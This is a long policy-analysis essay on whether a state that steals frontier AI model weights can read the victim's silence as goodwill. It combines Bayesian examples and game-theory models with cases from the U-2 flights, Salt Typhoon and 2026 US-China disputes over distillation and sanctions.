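The victim may not have noticed the attack. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or internal sabotage. European security researchers eventually found the worm (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*).

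A victim that notices the theft may not know whom to blame. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks, traced them to Abu Dhabi, initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A government that remembers such mistakes might prefer to wait before responding.

Sometimes a victim stays quiet because it knows the culprit but can't punish it. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, argue that accusing an attacker you can't punish only makes you look weak. They give the same explanation for Japan's silence when China stopped selling it rare earths to win the release of a fishing captain.

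An accusation can also reveal how the victim discovered the theft, and governments will tolerate a lot to protect a source. In January 1960, senators sharply questioned Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, about his figures for Soviet missiles. According to an internal CIA history (1992), he couldn't tell them that the figures were based on photographs from secret flights.

Other victims regard spying as normal because they do it themselves, or they care more about a trade deal or summit than about the theft. Still others are preparing a response that the public won't see. The Obama administration reportedly decided on covert cyber operations against Russia over its interference in the 2016 election, as Winter-Levy (2019) mentions in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*.

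Finally, the victim may be showing restraint. This is the explanation a thief would like to believe, and it has plenty of competition.

When AI weights are stolen, the silence may be the company's, the government's or both. The company may keep quiet to avoid frightening customers, and its government may not think the theft is its business. Edwards and colleagues note that the United States has historically been reluctant to take responsibility for protecting commercial networks, which complicated its response when North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014. CSET adds that messages from officials and companies are more credible when they are compatible. If only one of them complains, the thief has two conflicting responses to interpret.

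### How far should silence move the thief?

Suppose the thief starts out 40% confident that the victim is benign. Victims fail to notice 60% of thefts, whichever type they are. A benign victim that notices stays silent with probability 0.5 and a hostile one with probability 0.3. (As before, the numbers are invented.)

A benign victim is then silent with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and a hostile one with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.72, or about 1.11, which raises the thief's belief that the victim is benign from 40% to about 43%. If the thief knows that the victim noticed the theft, the ratio is 0.5/0.3 and the belief rises to about 53%. In the first version of the racing example, the rival should hold back if this belief is above 50%, so the thief's decision could depend on whether it knows the victim noticed.

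Only a victim that noticed the theft can protest, so the likelihood ratio of a protest is 0.5/0.7 however many thefts go unnoticed. With these numbers, a protest lowers the thief's belief by eight points, to about 32%, while silence from a victim that may not know about the theft changes it by less than three points.

Failure to notice is only one way for a victim to be silent without choosing to be. More generally, let *q* be the probability that the victim really had a choice to make. If a benign victim with a choice stays silent with probability *b* and a hostile one with probability *h*, the likelihood ratio of silence is

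(1 − *q* + *qb*) / (1 − *q* + *qh*)

When *q* is 1, the ratio is *b*/*h*, and silence is the strongest evidence it can be. As *q* falls towards 0, the ratio approaches 1 and silence loses its value as evidence. The table shows how the 53% changes when something else is in doubt.

| What the thief believes | Chance of silence if benign | Chance of silence if hostile | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
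| The victim noticed and had a real choice | 0.50 | 0.30 | 53% |
| There is a 60% chance it didn't notice | 0.80 | 0.72 | 43% |
| It noticed, but there is a 50% chance it had no way to respond | 0.75 | 0.65 | 43% |
| It noticed, but nine victims in ten let such thefts pass anyway | 0.95 | 0.93 | 41% |
| It noticed, and a hostile state finds silence just as easy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 40% |

The probabilities also multiply. If the chance of noticing is 40%, the chance of having a usable response is 50%, and only one victim in ten would normally respond, then *q* is 0.02 and silence raises the belief from 40% to 40.1%.

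A thief can therefore read silence as evidence of good intentions only under four conditions:

- The thief knows that the victim detected the theft, and that it knows who did it.
- Victims of such thefts normally respond.
- This victim could have responded.
- Silence costs something that a hostile state would be less willing to pay.

The victim can meet the first condition itself by telling the thief privately that it knows about the theft, or by expelling the intruders in a way they are bound to notice. Either step reveals something about what the victim can detect, which is a reason to avoid both.

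A muted response can count as a signal only if there is a standard to compare it with. No state has publicly admitted losing a frontier model, so nobody knows what a normal response looks like. Governments could create a standard by saying in advance how seriously they would take weight theft, as Hendrycks and colleagues want them to.

A victim can't establish that it could have hit back just by saying so, because a helpless state would also want the thief to believe that. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate but can't prove it. In some equilibria of the game, the defender gains by sending noisy signals, so an attacker has good reason to doubt them.

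### What does silence cost?

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models a state that can send a private reassurance to a nervous counterpart at a cost. That cost must be neither too low nor too high, as with the concessions in Kydd's model. Within that range, normal types sometimes send the message after an alarming experience, and bad types copy them just often enough to leave the receiver exactly undecided.

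In this model, the receiver holds back only if it thinks the probability that the other side will keep the peace is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ − *g*). Peace is worth 1, *g* is the payoff from striking while the other side holds back, and ℓ is the loss from holding back while the other side strikes. If *g* is 0.5 and ℓ is 1, this threshold is two-thirds. A successful reassurance raises the receiver's belief exactly to the threshold.

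Silence can hurt a victim state in three ways: critics at home call it weak, it gives up a chance to punish the thief, and it may invite more theft. The risk of more theft is the most likely of these to distinguish hostile states from benign ones, because a state that means to dominate others depends on keeping its lead. But a victim can say nothing in public and still secure its next model. That removes much of the risk, so a hostile state can stay silent too.

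Private restraint can also become public. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, private reassurance makes conflict less likely to start and doesn't prolong a conflict that starts anyway. But if messages sometimes leak, a leak can settle both sides into lasting peace when the reassurance succeeded, or lasting distrust when it failed. If a president quietly let a theft pass and voters later learned that the thief had come back for the next model, the next president would inherit a public failure of reassurance.

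### Explaining silence without goodwill

Edwards and colleagues built a game that explains silence without referring to the victim's intentions. An attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame it publicly. Some attackers are vulnerable to blame, because the victim can strike back or exposure would embarrass them, and others aren't. The victim gains *g* (a different *g* from the one above) if it blames a vulnerable attacker and loses *c*, through reputational damage or reprisals, if it blames an invulnerable one. If it says nothing, it loses *N*, mainly through public outcry.

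A victim that knows what it is dealing with always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if *N* is greater than *c*. A victim that doesn't know faces a cost *C* for blaming an invulnerable attacker and a cost *n* for inaction, and it should speak up if it thinks the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

With *C* at 4, *n* at 1 and *g* at 2, the threshold is 50%. If newspapers cover the story and *n* rises to 3, the threshold falls to about 17%. A victim that thought its attacker was 30% likely to be vulnerable would have kept quiet before the coverage and would accuse the attacker after it, even though the victim's intentions had not changed.

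Edwards and colleagues think something like this happened after Russian hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee. The US government was slow to name Russia and did so as public pressure mounted, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

A thief that understood its victim through this game would take silence to mean that the victim couldn't hurt it, or wasn't sure it could. In the game, an invulnerable attacker should always attack, so a victim that kept quiet out of goodwill would risk looking helpless and being robbed again.

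A victim state's intentions could affect its cost *c*. A hostile state might worry less about reprisals, which would lower *c* and make silence a mildly good sign. Or, with a lead to protect, it might worry more, which would have the opposite effect. The game doesn't determine which is true.

Even with hindsight, scholars can disagree about why a victim stayed silent. Baliga and colleagues cite Stuxnet as an attack that the victim failed to detect. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Iran's failure to accuse anyone immediately would have been rational if Iran thought the attackers were invulnerable. These explanations could both be right if they apply to different months.

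### How a third country can silence the victim

Baliga and colleagues study a victim with several possible attackers and imperfect evidence about which of them struck. The victim gains by punishing the guilty state and loses by punishing an innocent one. If the loss is 1 and the gain is 0.3, it should retaliate only if it is more than 70% sure that it has identified the attacker.

How sure the victim can be about who attacked it depends partly on who else is hacking. Suppose the traces of a theft are four times as likely if China did it as if Russia did, and that the two are equally active. The victim should be 80% sure that it was China, and it retaliates. If Russia then becomes three times as active as China, the same traces make the victim only 57% sure, and it does nothing, even though its attitude to China hasn't changed. In the full model this effect reinforces itself, because each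 attacker is harder to identify when others are active and so attacks more.

Attackers exploit this. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

Baliga and colleagues also conclude that a victim able to announce a binding policy in advance should retaliate more than it otherwise would after some kinds of attack, but perhaps less when attribution is especially ambiguous. They had argued for this mixture a year earlier in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), which opens with a hypothetical theft of fighter-jet plans that appears to come from China but might not. Because such restraint is good deterrence policy, a state bent on domination would find it as useful as any other state would. The thief should therefore give the victim's silence little weight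 unless the evidence clearly identified the thief.

### Rivals that keep each other's secrets

In some cases the victim knew exactly what was going on and could have said so, but didn't. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. By early 1952 US intelligence agencies had concluded that a "de facto air war" existed, with as many as 30,000 Russians involved and more than 150 of their aircraft flying combat missions daily. The US government kept this secret, and the documents stayed classified for about half a century.

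The political scientist Austin Carson called this "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and developed the idea in his 2018 book, *Secret Wars*. Both governments wanted to keep the war inside Korea. If the American public had learned that Russians were killing American airmen, hawks would have demanded a response neither government wanted. Keeping the fighting secret also let each side see that the other accepted limits. Carson examined 16 interventions in four wars. The reviewer John Schuessler reports in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) that the theory got 12 right, in both outcome and process.

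A state can send a message by staying silent, and its rivals can understand it. In Korea, Washington signaled that it wanted a limited war by staying silent about the Soviet pilots, though it kept shooting at them throughout. A state with aggressive long-term plans could want to avoid a larger war just as much.

Schuessler also sees a tension in the theory, which requires escalation to be so disastrous that everyone wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that everyone worries about it. He suspects that much depends on the stakes being moderate, since the great powers could tolerate losing these conflicts. Governments that expect AI to determine which states dominate others may not see weight theft as a tolerable loss. If such a government is silent about a theft, the thief should perhaps first consider that it doesn't know about the theft or has responded in secret.

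It is also uncertain how well this kind of secrecy works online. Winter-Levy points out that Carson's book contains little about cyberspace and that private investigators now expose many covert operations. A victim can't help the attacker keep a theft quiet if a security company publishes a report on it.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that states can use secret actions as signals, drawing on American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. They say a covert operation is credible because it uses up resources, risks a counter-escalation and exposes the leader to trouble at home. O'Rourke (2017), reviewing the paper in *Article Review 76*, finds it persuasive but notes that an open intervention would use more resources and carry greater risks of both escalation and domestic trouble. The target might therefore read the secrecy as weakness. It might also fail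 to recognise the operation as a signal, since states have many other reasons to act in secret.

A small hidden reply from the robbed state might signal more than silence. If the state wipes only the server the hackers used, the thief learns that the victim noticed the theft, identified who did it and could reach them. That meets the first condition and much of the third, and the victim's public silence afterward looks much more like a decision. But Carson and Yarhi-Milo's theory is about resolve, a state's determination to protect its interests, and a hostile state can also be very determined.

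### Restraint in retaliation is not restraint with a lead

Suppose the thief becomes certain that the victim chose not to retaliate. It has learned that this government avoids confrontation when confrontation would be dangerous. It still doesn't know what it wanted to find out, which is how the government would behave with an AI lead so large that confronting anyone would carry no danger. Patell and Guest's power-shift problem applies here as it does to gifts.

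A muted response might even be evidence of hostility. A hostile state that expects to have a decisive model in a year has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel now, while its data centres are still vulnerable. A benign state might retaliate hard, to deter the next theft or because it fears what the thief will do with the model. If a benign victim would stay silent with probability 0.3 and a hostile one with probability 0.5, a silence that the thief knew to be deliberate would lower its belief that the victim is benign from 40% to about 29%.

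### Why Moscow put up with the U-2

The U-2, an American spy plane, flew at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. It first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Six days later the Soviet government delivered a strong protest note describing the routes of the first two flights. The note blamed a twin-engine bomber and left out Moscow and Leningrad, where Soviet radar had lost track of the plane. The United States replied that no American "military planes" had flown over the country, which was true because the CIA ran the programme.

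Eisenhower temporarily stopped the flights. He remarked that if the Soviets did the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". By that standard the Soviet reaction was mild. A vigorous Soviet note in March 1958 led him to stop the flights again, this time for more than 16 months, but the Soviets did not campaign publicly against them.

Soviet leaders wanted to stop the U-2 flights, though they didn't publicize them. In 1956 Khrushchev told the American general Nathan Twining, "We will shoot down uninvited guests", according to CIA's *The U-2 Program*. His air force tried, and American analysts studying the first U-2 photographs saw MiG fighters climbing towards the plane and falling away. The U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* explains that without proof of who was responsible, Moscow had nothing to gain from publicity,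 which would have drawn attention to its inability to stop the flights.

The Soviet Union's forceful response to intruders it could reach supports this explanation. In 1958 an American spy balloon came down in Poland, and Moscow displayed its camera equipment to the world's press. That September an unarmed American aircraft strayed into Soviet Armenia, and Soviet fighters shot it down. Moscow responded that same year with diplomatic notes to intruders it couldn't reach.

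On 9 April 1960, a U-2 photographed nuclear and missile test sites, and Moscow sent no protest note. Eisenhower had already agreed to another flight, and the lack of a protest made him more willing to go ahead. George Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, later said that the silence "was virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie." Khrushchev gave a different explanation in his memoirs, writing that new missiles capable of hitting the plane were already in place but their crews had been "caught napping". He may also have wanted to avoid a dispute before a summit in Paris, due to begin on 16 May. On 1 May a Soviet missile shot down the next U-2, flown by Gary Powers.

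State Department historians think Khrushchev would have gone on with the summit if Eisenhower had denied knowing about the flights and the United States had apologised. Eisenhower instead took responsibility for the flights and defended them as necessary. Doing nothing after that would have amounted to conceding an American right to spy, and the Soviet delegation left Paris. The episode fits Winter-Levy's distinction between knowing about something and acknowledging it. Khrushchev had known about the flights for four years, but he couldn't let Eisenhower's public acknowledgement pass.

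American officials thus learned a good deal about Soviet air defences from four years of limited protests, but very little about Soviet intentions. They lost a plane the one time they treated Soviet silence as permission.

### Why satellites were different

Satellites soon took over the U-2's work. Soviet diplomats at first wanted to ban spying from space, but they dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own reconnaissance satellites. In May 1972 the American and Soviet governments accepted the practice in writing, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles. Each would check the other's compliance by "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites when used for this purpose, and not to hide things deliberately from them.

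By 1972 the Soviet Union had tested a weapon for destroying satellites, so it was choosing to leave American ones alone. It had no such choice when it left the U-2 alone. Each country was also photographing the other from orbit and wanted to continue. By contrast, although the Soviets had built a high-altitude plane too, the CIA doesn't believe it ever tried to overfly the continental United States.

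Above all, neither side had to guess what the other's silence meant, because the agreements set out what each would tolerate. The promise not to conceal missiles was also a modest signal of intent, because it burdens a state planning a secret build-up more than one that isn't. A hostile state might still sign, though, if it gained more from observing the other side than it lost by exposing its own missiles.

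Weight theft is more like the U-2 flights than like satellite reconnaissance. The state with the better models has less to gain from mutual theft than its rival does, so it has little reason to accept the practice as a rule. Theft also gives the thief a model it can use, whereas a satellite photograph of a missile provides only information. The closest AI equivalent of the 1972 agreements would give each state the right to inspect the other's models without copying them.

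## What could Beijing infer from American responses to Chinese theft?

Nobody has publicly caught China stealing the weights of a frontier model, so a Chinese official trying to predict or interpret the American reaction would have to look at responses to other thefts. American officials have blamed Chinese hackers for taking personnel files, telephone data and company secrets. In 2026 they also accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training models on the outputs of American ones. American responses have ranged from open admiration to sanctions.

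### Personnel files and trade secrets in 2015

In the summer of 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people. The records included forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relatives and foreign friends. This information would help a foreign spy service choose whom to approach. The Obama administration did not formally blame China. The *Washington Post* reported at the time that officials were reluctant to reveal their evidence.

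James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, was less discreet. According to CyberScoop's *While White House demands deterrence, Trump shrugs*, he said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" for the operation and added that the United States wouldn't have hesitated for a minute given the chance. He considered the theft passive intelligence collection, not an attack.

That same summer the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen trade secrets. Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September, and during the visit he and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out, or knowingly support, the hacking of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover spying on governments, so it would not have prohibited the theft of the personnel files.

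It is unclear whether the pledge worked. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped steeply. But the drop began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye thought that military reforms in China and earlier American action had contributed. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The threat of sanctions may have reduced break-ins for a year or two, or Chinese hackers may have become harder to detect.

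Beijing could learn roughly where Washington drew a line: it accepted stealing government secrets as normal spying, but not stealing for companies. Beijing could learn much less about American intentions, because the line applies to every state that spies, including the United States. It is also unclear how Washington would apply the line to the theft of model weights. If China's Ministry of State Security stole a model for its own hackers, the theft would resemble that of the personnel files. If the ministry then passed the model to a Chinese company, the theft would resemble what Xi had promised to stop. An American official who knew only that the model had been stolen couldn't tell which had happened.

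### "You don't think we do that to them?"

In June 2025, the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo asked President Trump how he could negotiate with a country that had hacked the American telephone system and stolen intellectual property. "You don't think we do that to them?" he replied. "We do." He added that it was a nasty world, according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*. In August, he gave a similar answer about Russian hackers, saying that they were good at it but Americans were better.

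But a senior cyber official on his National Security Council had said in May that the United States needed a way to communicate that Chinese hacking was unacceptable. Sean Cairncross, his national cyber director, complained later that year that the country hadn't done a tremendous job of sending China that signal.

CyberScoop asked several American specialists what to make of the gap, and they disagreed:

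- Christopher Painter, who had been the State Department's top cyber official under Obama, thought the president was undermining his own government's message.
- Michael Daniel, Obama's cyber adviser at the White House, thought Trump had a point, because espionage is extremely difficult to deter.
- Erica Lonergan of Columbia University said that threats over espionage weren't credible, since everyone knows the United States does it too.
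- James Siebens of the Stimson Center expected a forceful response if a cyberattack ever killed people.
- Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati heard confidence in American hackers where others heard complacency.

Most of these people have worked in government or spent years studying the subject, and they couldn't agree on what their own president meant. An analyst in Beijing would have less to go on. None of the five offered goodwill towards China as the explanation.

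### The sanctions that never came

Investigators call the telephone hacking campaign Salt Typhoon. Over several years the hackers got into telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere, and into the network of one state's Army National Guard. They reportedly reached the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance.

On 3 December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over the campaign, to avoid derailing a trade truce with China. The administration would also hold off on major new export controls. The newspaper cited several unnamed American officials and other people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, but nobody seems to have denied it. When Axios asked the Treasury about it, a spokesperson declined to comment, and another official said only that the administration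 wanted good trade relations without compromising on security.

When Axios published *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025), the Trump administration hadn't punished anyone for Salt Typhoon, though the Biden administration had sanctioned one company in its last week in office. *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* went slightly too far in describing the Trump administration as having made no public response. In August 2025, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries had published a technical advisory that named three Chinese companies as helping the hackers.

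If the *Financial Times* was right, the shelved sanctions come closer than almost any other case to the kind of silence a thief could interpret. The United States had noticed the intrusion, knew who was responsible, and had sanctions ready but decided not to use them. Because of the leak, Beijing knew all of this too.

According to the same report, however, the administration shelved the sanctions for the sake of trade. Under the truce, China was to keep exporting rare earths, buy American crops and crack down on the ingredients of fentanyl. A government that meant to dominate China with AI would want the rare earths at least as much as a friendlier one. Suppose a benign administration would have shelved the sanctions with probability 0.8 and a hostile one with probability 0.75. The likelihood ratio is then 1.07, so a thief that had put the chance of a benign administration at 40% should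 raise it to 42%.

Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their words and actions against China during economic negotiations. He hoped the current restraint was only a short-term tactical decision, and pointed out that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber strikes were all still available. Beijing would have no way of knowing whether cyber strikes were already under way until they caused damage.

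### What Trump says he told Xi

On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks and espionage with Xi. He said he had, and that Xi had replied by talking about American attacks on China. "We spy like hell on them too," Trump told them, according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). He claimed to have told Xi that the United States was doing a lot to China that China didn't know about.

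The reporters also asked about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who have infiltrated American power grids and water systems. US officials believe the group is preparing to cause disruption if China invades Taiwan. Trump said "you don't know that", then conceded that it was very possible.

This is only Trump's side of the conversation, and neither the White House nor the Chinese embassy immediately commented. If he reported it accurately, the two leaders came closer than usual to admitting that each spies on the other and expects to continue, somewhat as the Americans and Soviets accepted each other's spy satellites. But they wrote nothing down, and nobody outside the room can say whether the understanding, if there was one, would cover a frontier model. The only new fact Xi could take from the conversation is that American hackers may be inside Chinese networks he thinks are secure,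 which is not reassuring.

### Louder about distillation

Washington was much less relaxed about AI companies. In April 2026 the White House and the State Department both took up distillation. On 24 April the State Department sent a cable telling diplomats around the world to discuss it with foreign governments. Reuters saw the cable, and its phrase about the "extraction and distillation" of American models is quoted in the introduction to a reprint of *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), a commentary by the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian. Around the same time a House committee on China published a report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*.

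In July American officials accused Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, of copying American models, and threatened sanctions. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation on an industrial scale, allegedly with the Chinese government's knowledge (China Economic Review, *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations*, 2026).

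If the Chinese government merely knows what its companies are doing, as alleged, its position is similar to that of an American government that knows its companies guard their weights badly. Each government could have intervened but didn't, and each can blame its companies.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee finished a joint seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. They recommended penalizing "illicit extraction". In the foreword, the two chairmen wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap, but they described companies using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers.

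Other people also blur the line between distillation and weight theft. Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), for example, is about distillation. None of these American statements includes a claim that anyone took a file of weights. A distiller is a customer, usually a dishonest one, so the company it copies can ban its accounts, but the company can't cut off a hacker who has copied the weights.

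Beijing would therefore be mistaken to predict the American reaction to weight theft from the public complaints about distillation. The reaction could well be harsher, since the loss is greater and the act is theft rather than a breach of terms of service. It could also be quieter. American agencies can publish an advisory on distillation without revealing much, because the companies have already complained in public. If the agencies learned of a weight theft from a source inside the Ministry of State Security, they would have the same reason to keep quiet as in 2015.

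The November restrictions on chips are even harder to interpret. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, and a new rule now requires licences for data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power. Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart, and the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

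The rule is poor evidence of how Washington responds to copying, though a Chinese official might take it as punishment for distillation. The United States has been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2022, well before the dispute over distillation, and would probably have closed this gap anyway.

### Two summits and five companies

Xi came to Washington in late September 2026, about two weeks after the advisory. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also launched an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce, which was due to expire in November, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). None of these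 measures deals with theft or distillation, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition as unresolved.

Less than a month later, on 19 October, Washington did sanction Chinese companies over stolen AI technology. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, had taken thousands of pages of confidential material about its AI infrastructure while secretly working with companies in China. The case did not involve weights or distillation. The State Department named five entities: Ding's start-up Zhisuan, an incubator called MiraclePlus that had given it seed money, and three others linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions freeze the companies' property and prohibit nearly all dealings with them except importing their goods, according to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 19, 2026* (2026). The Treasury's notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual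 Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), came with a general licence that permits some transactions the sanctions would otherwise forbid.

These sanctions show that the truce did not rule out every punishment for theft. They came two and a half years after prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, so a thief would have been wrong to take the delay as forgiveness.

But the punishment was cautious. It targeted a start-up and its investors, not the Ministry of State Security. The jury had convicted Ding of theft of trade secrets and of economic espionage, which in American law means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal,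 but for now the American courts treat the case as theft by an individual.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Xi met Trump at the airport, which China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes as a break with nearly five decades of precedent. The two men called each other friends. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the latest restrictions, sat beside Trump. Asked about a Chinese executive whom American intelligence believes to be a spy, Trump joked that officials suspected any pretty woman from China.

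China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found that the disputes over AI chips and export controls had not changed. The published accounts show no sign that the leaders agreed on anything about theft. As of early December, Washington doesn't seem to have carried out its threat to sanction Moonshot for distillation.

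### How Beijing answered

The Chinese government denied everything. On 27 July, after the accusation against Moonshot, it complained that American companies trained their own models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). Trump had already made the point that both sides do it.

Two Chinese ministries replied to the September advisory within a day or so. The Foreign Ministry called it unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique and common industry practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale, and accused Washington of anxiety and double standards. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*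 (2026) also reports that the ministry offered constructive talks and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

Two weeks later, just before Xi's visit, the Communist Party's main newspaper returned to the subject. People's Daily's *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026) interprets the advisory as part of an attempt to monopolise computing power and suppress competition. In July, the Beijing news site Qianlong had made the commercial version of this argument in *真相丨中国AI靠蒸馏“窃取美国知识产权”？* (2026) ("Truth: Does Chinese AI 'steal American intellectual property' by distillation?"). It argues that distillation is at most a breach of contract, a point it credits to an American witness at a Senate hearing, and that American AI giants are lobbying their government to get rid of open-source competitors.

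Some of this is what any accused government would say. But the disagreement about whether distillation is theft affects what an American response can signal. A victim can show restraint only over something that the other side accepts as a wrong, or at least as something the victim could reasonably be angry about. If Chinese officials sincerely think that distillation is ordinary business, they will see no restraint when the American government ignores it, and they will see an objection as a provocation. Weight theft would be different, because hardly anyone regards breaking into a company's servers as ordinary business, though China would no doubt deny having done it.

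According to Xiao, the belief that China's rise in AI depends on American technology is shaping policy in Washington "whether fully substantiated or not". Xiao thus treats the American accusations as sincere, while the ministries treat them as a pretext. The difference matters to anyone estimating American intentions, since a frightened government that wanted only to protect itself might well publish such an advisory in good faith, whereas a government that needed a pretext presumably has plans it can't defend openly.

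### Did anyone in China take mildness for goodwill?

No Chinese official or scholar seems to have said publicly that American restraint over hacking shows good intentions.

Scholars who comment on the warmth between the two leaders tend to discount it. Before the September visit, an interviewer asked Zheng Yongnian, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, what the unusually grand reception signalled. Zheng first pointed to Trump's personal style, which also breaks with diplomatic tradition towards allies such as Canada and Japan (translated in Zhou 2026, *Why China-US Decoupling is Unworkable*). In Bayesian terms, Zheng was saying that Trump would act this way whatever he intended towards China.

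Zhu Feng, head of the school of international studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year. He also said it wouldn't change the fundamental American choice to compete with China, and that nobody should have "excessive illusions".

Xiao's other writing in 2026 takes distrust for granted and asks what the two countries can do anyway. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argued in March that they might never be partners in AI but shared a duty not to create a catastrophe together. In May, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Xiao called the whole idea of an AI race deeply problematic. By September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao wanted practical cooperation to go on alongside competition. None of these proposals needs China to believe that the United States is benign. (AI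 Safety in China cautions that such scholars don't speak for the government, though they help to shape the debate.)

This silence is weak evidence, however. China officially denies the hacking, so no Chinese official could publicly thank Washington for overlooking it. If someone in the Ministry of State Security did conclude from the shelved sanctions that Trump meant well, that conclusion would be classified. The public material can show only that the people free to comment were unimpressed.

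### Which explanations of the silence fit?

It helps to set out who took what.

| Year of response | What the thieves took | Who took it, in the American account | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Personnel files | Chinese hackers, though Washington never formally said so | No formal blame |
| 2015 | Trade secrets | Hackers working for Chinese companies' benefit | Threat of sanctions, then Xi's pledge |
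| 2025 | Telephone data | Hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security | Technical advisory, sanctions reportedly shelved |
| 2026 | Answers from AI models (distillation) | Chinese AI companies | Public accusations and threats of sanctions |
| 2026 | Google's trade secrets | One engineer, who worked with Chinese companies | Prosecution, then sanctions on five companies |

Washington knew about the theft of the personnel files and about Salt Typhoon, and had a good idea who was behind them, so ignorance doesn't explain any of its mild responses. Helplessness doesn't explain them either, because the Obama administration was threatening China with sanctions over trade secrets in the same months when it said little about the files.

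American responses best fit the old distinction between spying for the state, which Washington also does, and stealing for companies, which accounts for every row of the table. Obama and Xi based their 2015 pledge on this distinction, and Trump invoked the first half of it when he said that both sides spy. Trade explains the timing of the Salt Typhoon decision and perhaps the choice of small targets in October 2026. The wish to protect sources probably influenced the response in 2015. A hidden response is possible in every case, and Trump has more or less claimed one.

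Every row can be explained without goodwill. That doesn't prove goodwill was absent, but a careful analyst in Beijing would have no reason to infer it.

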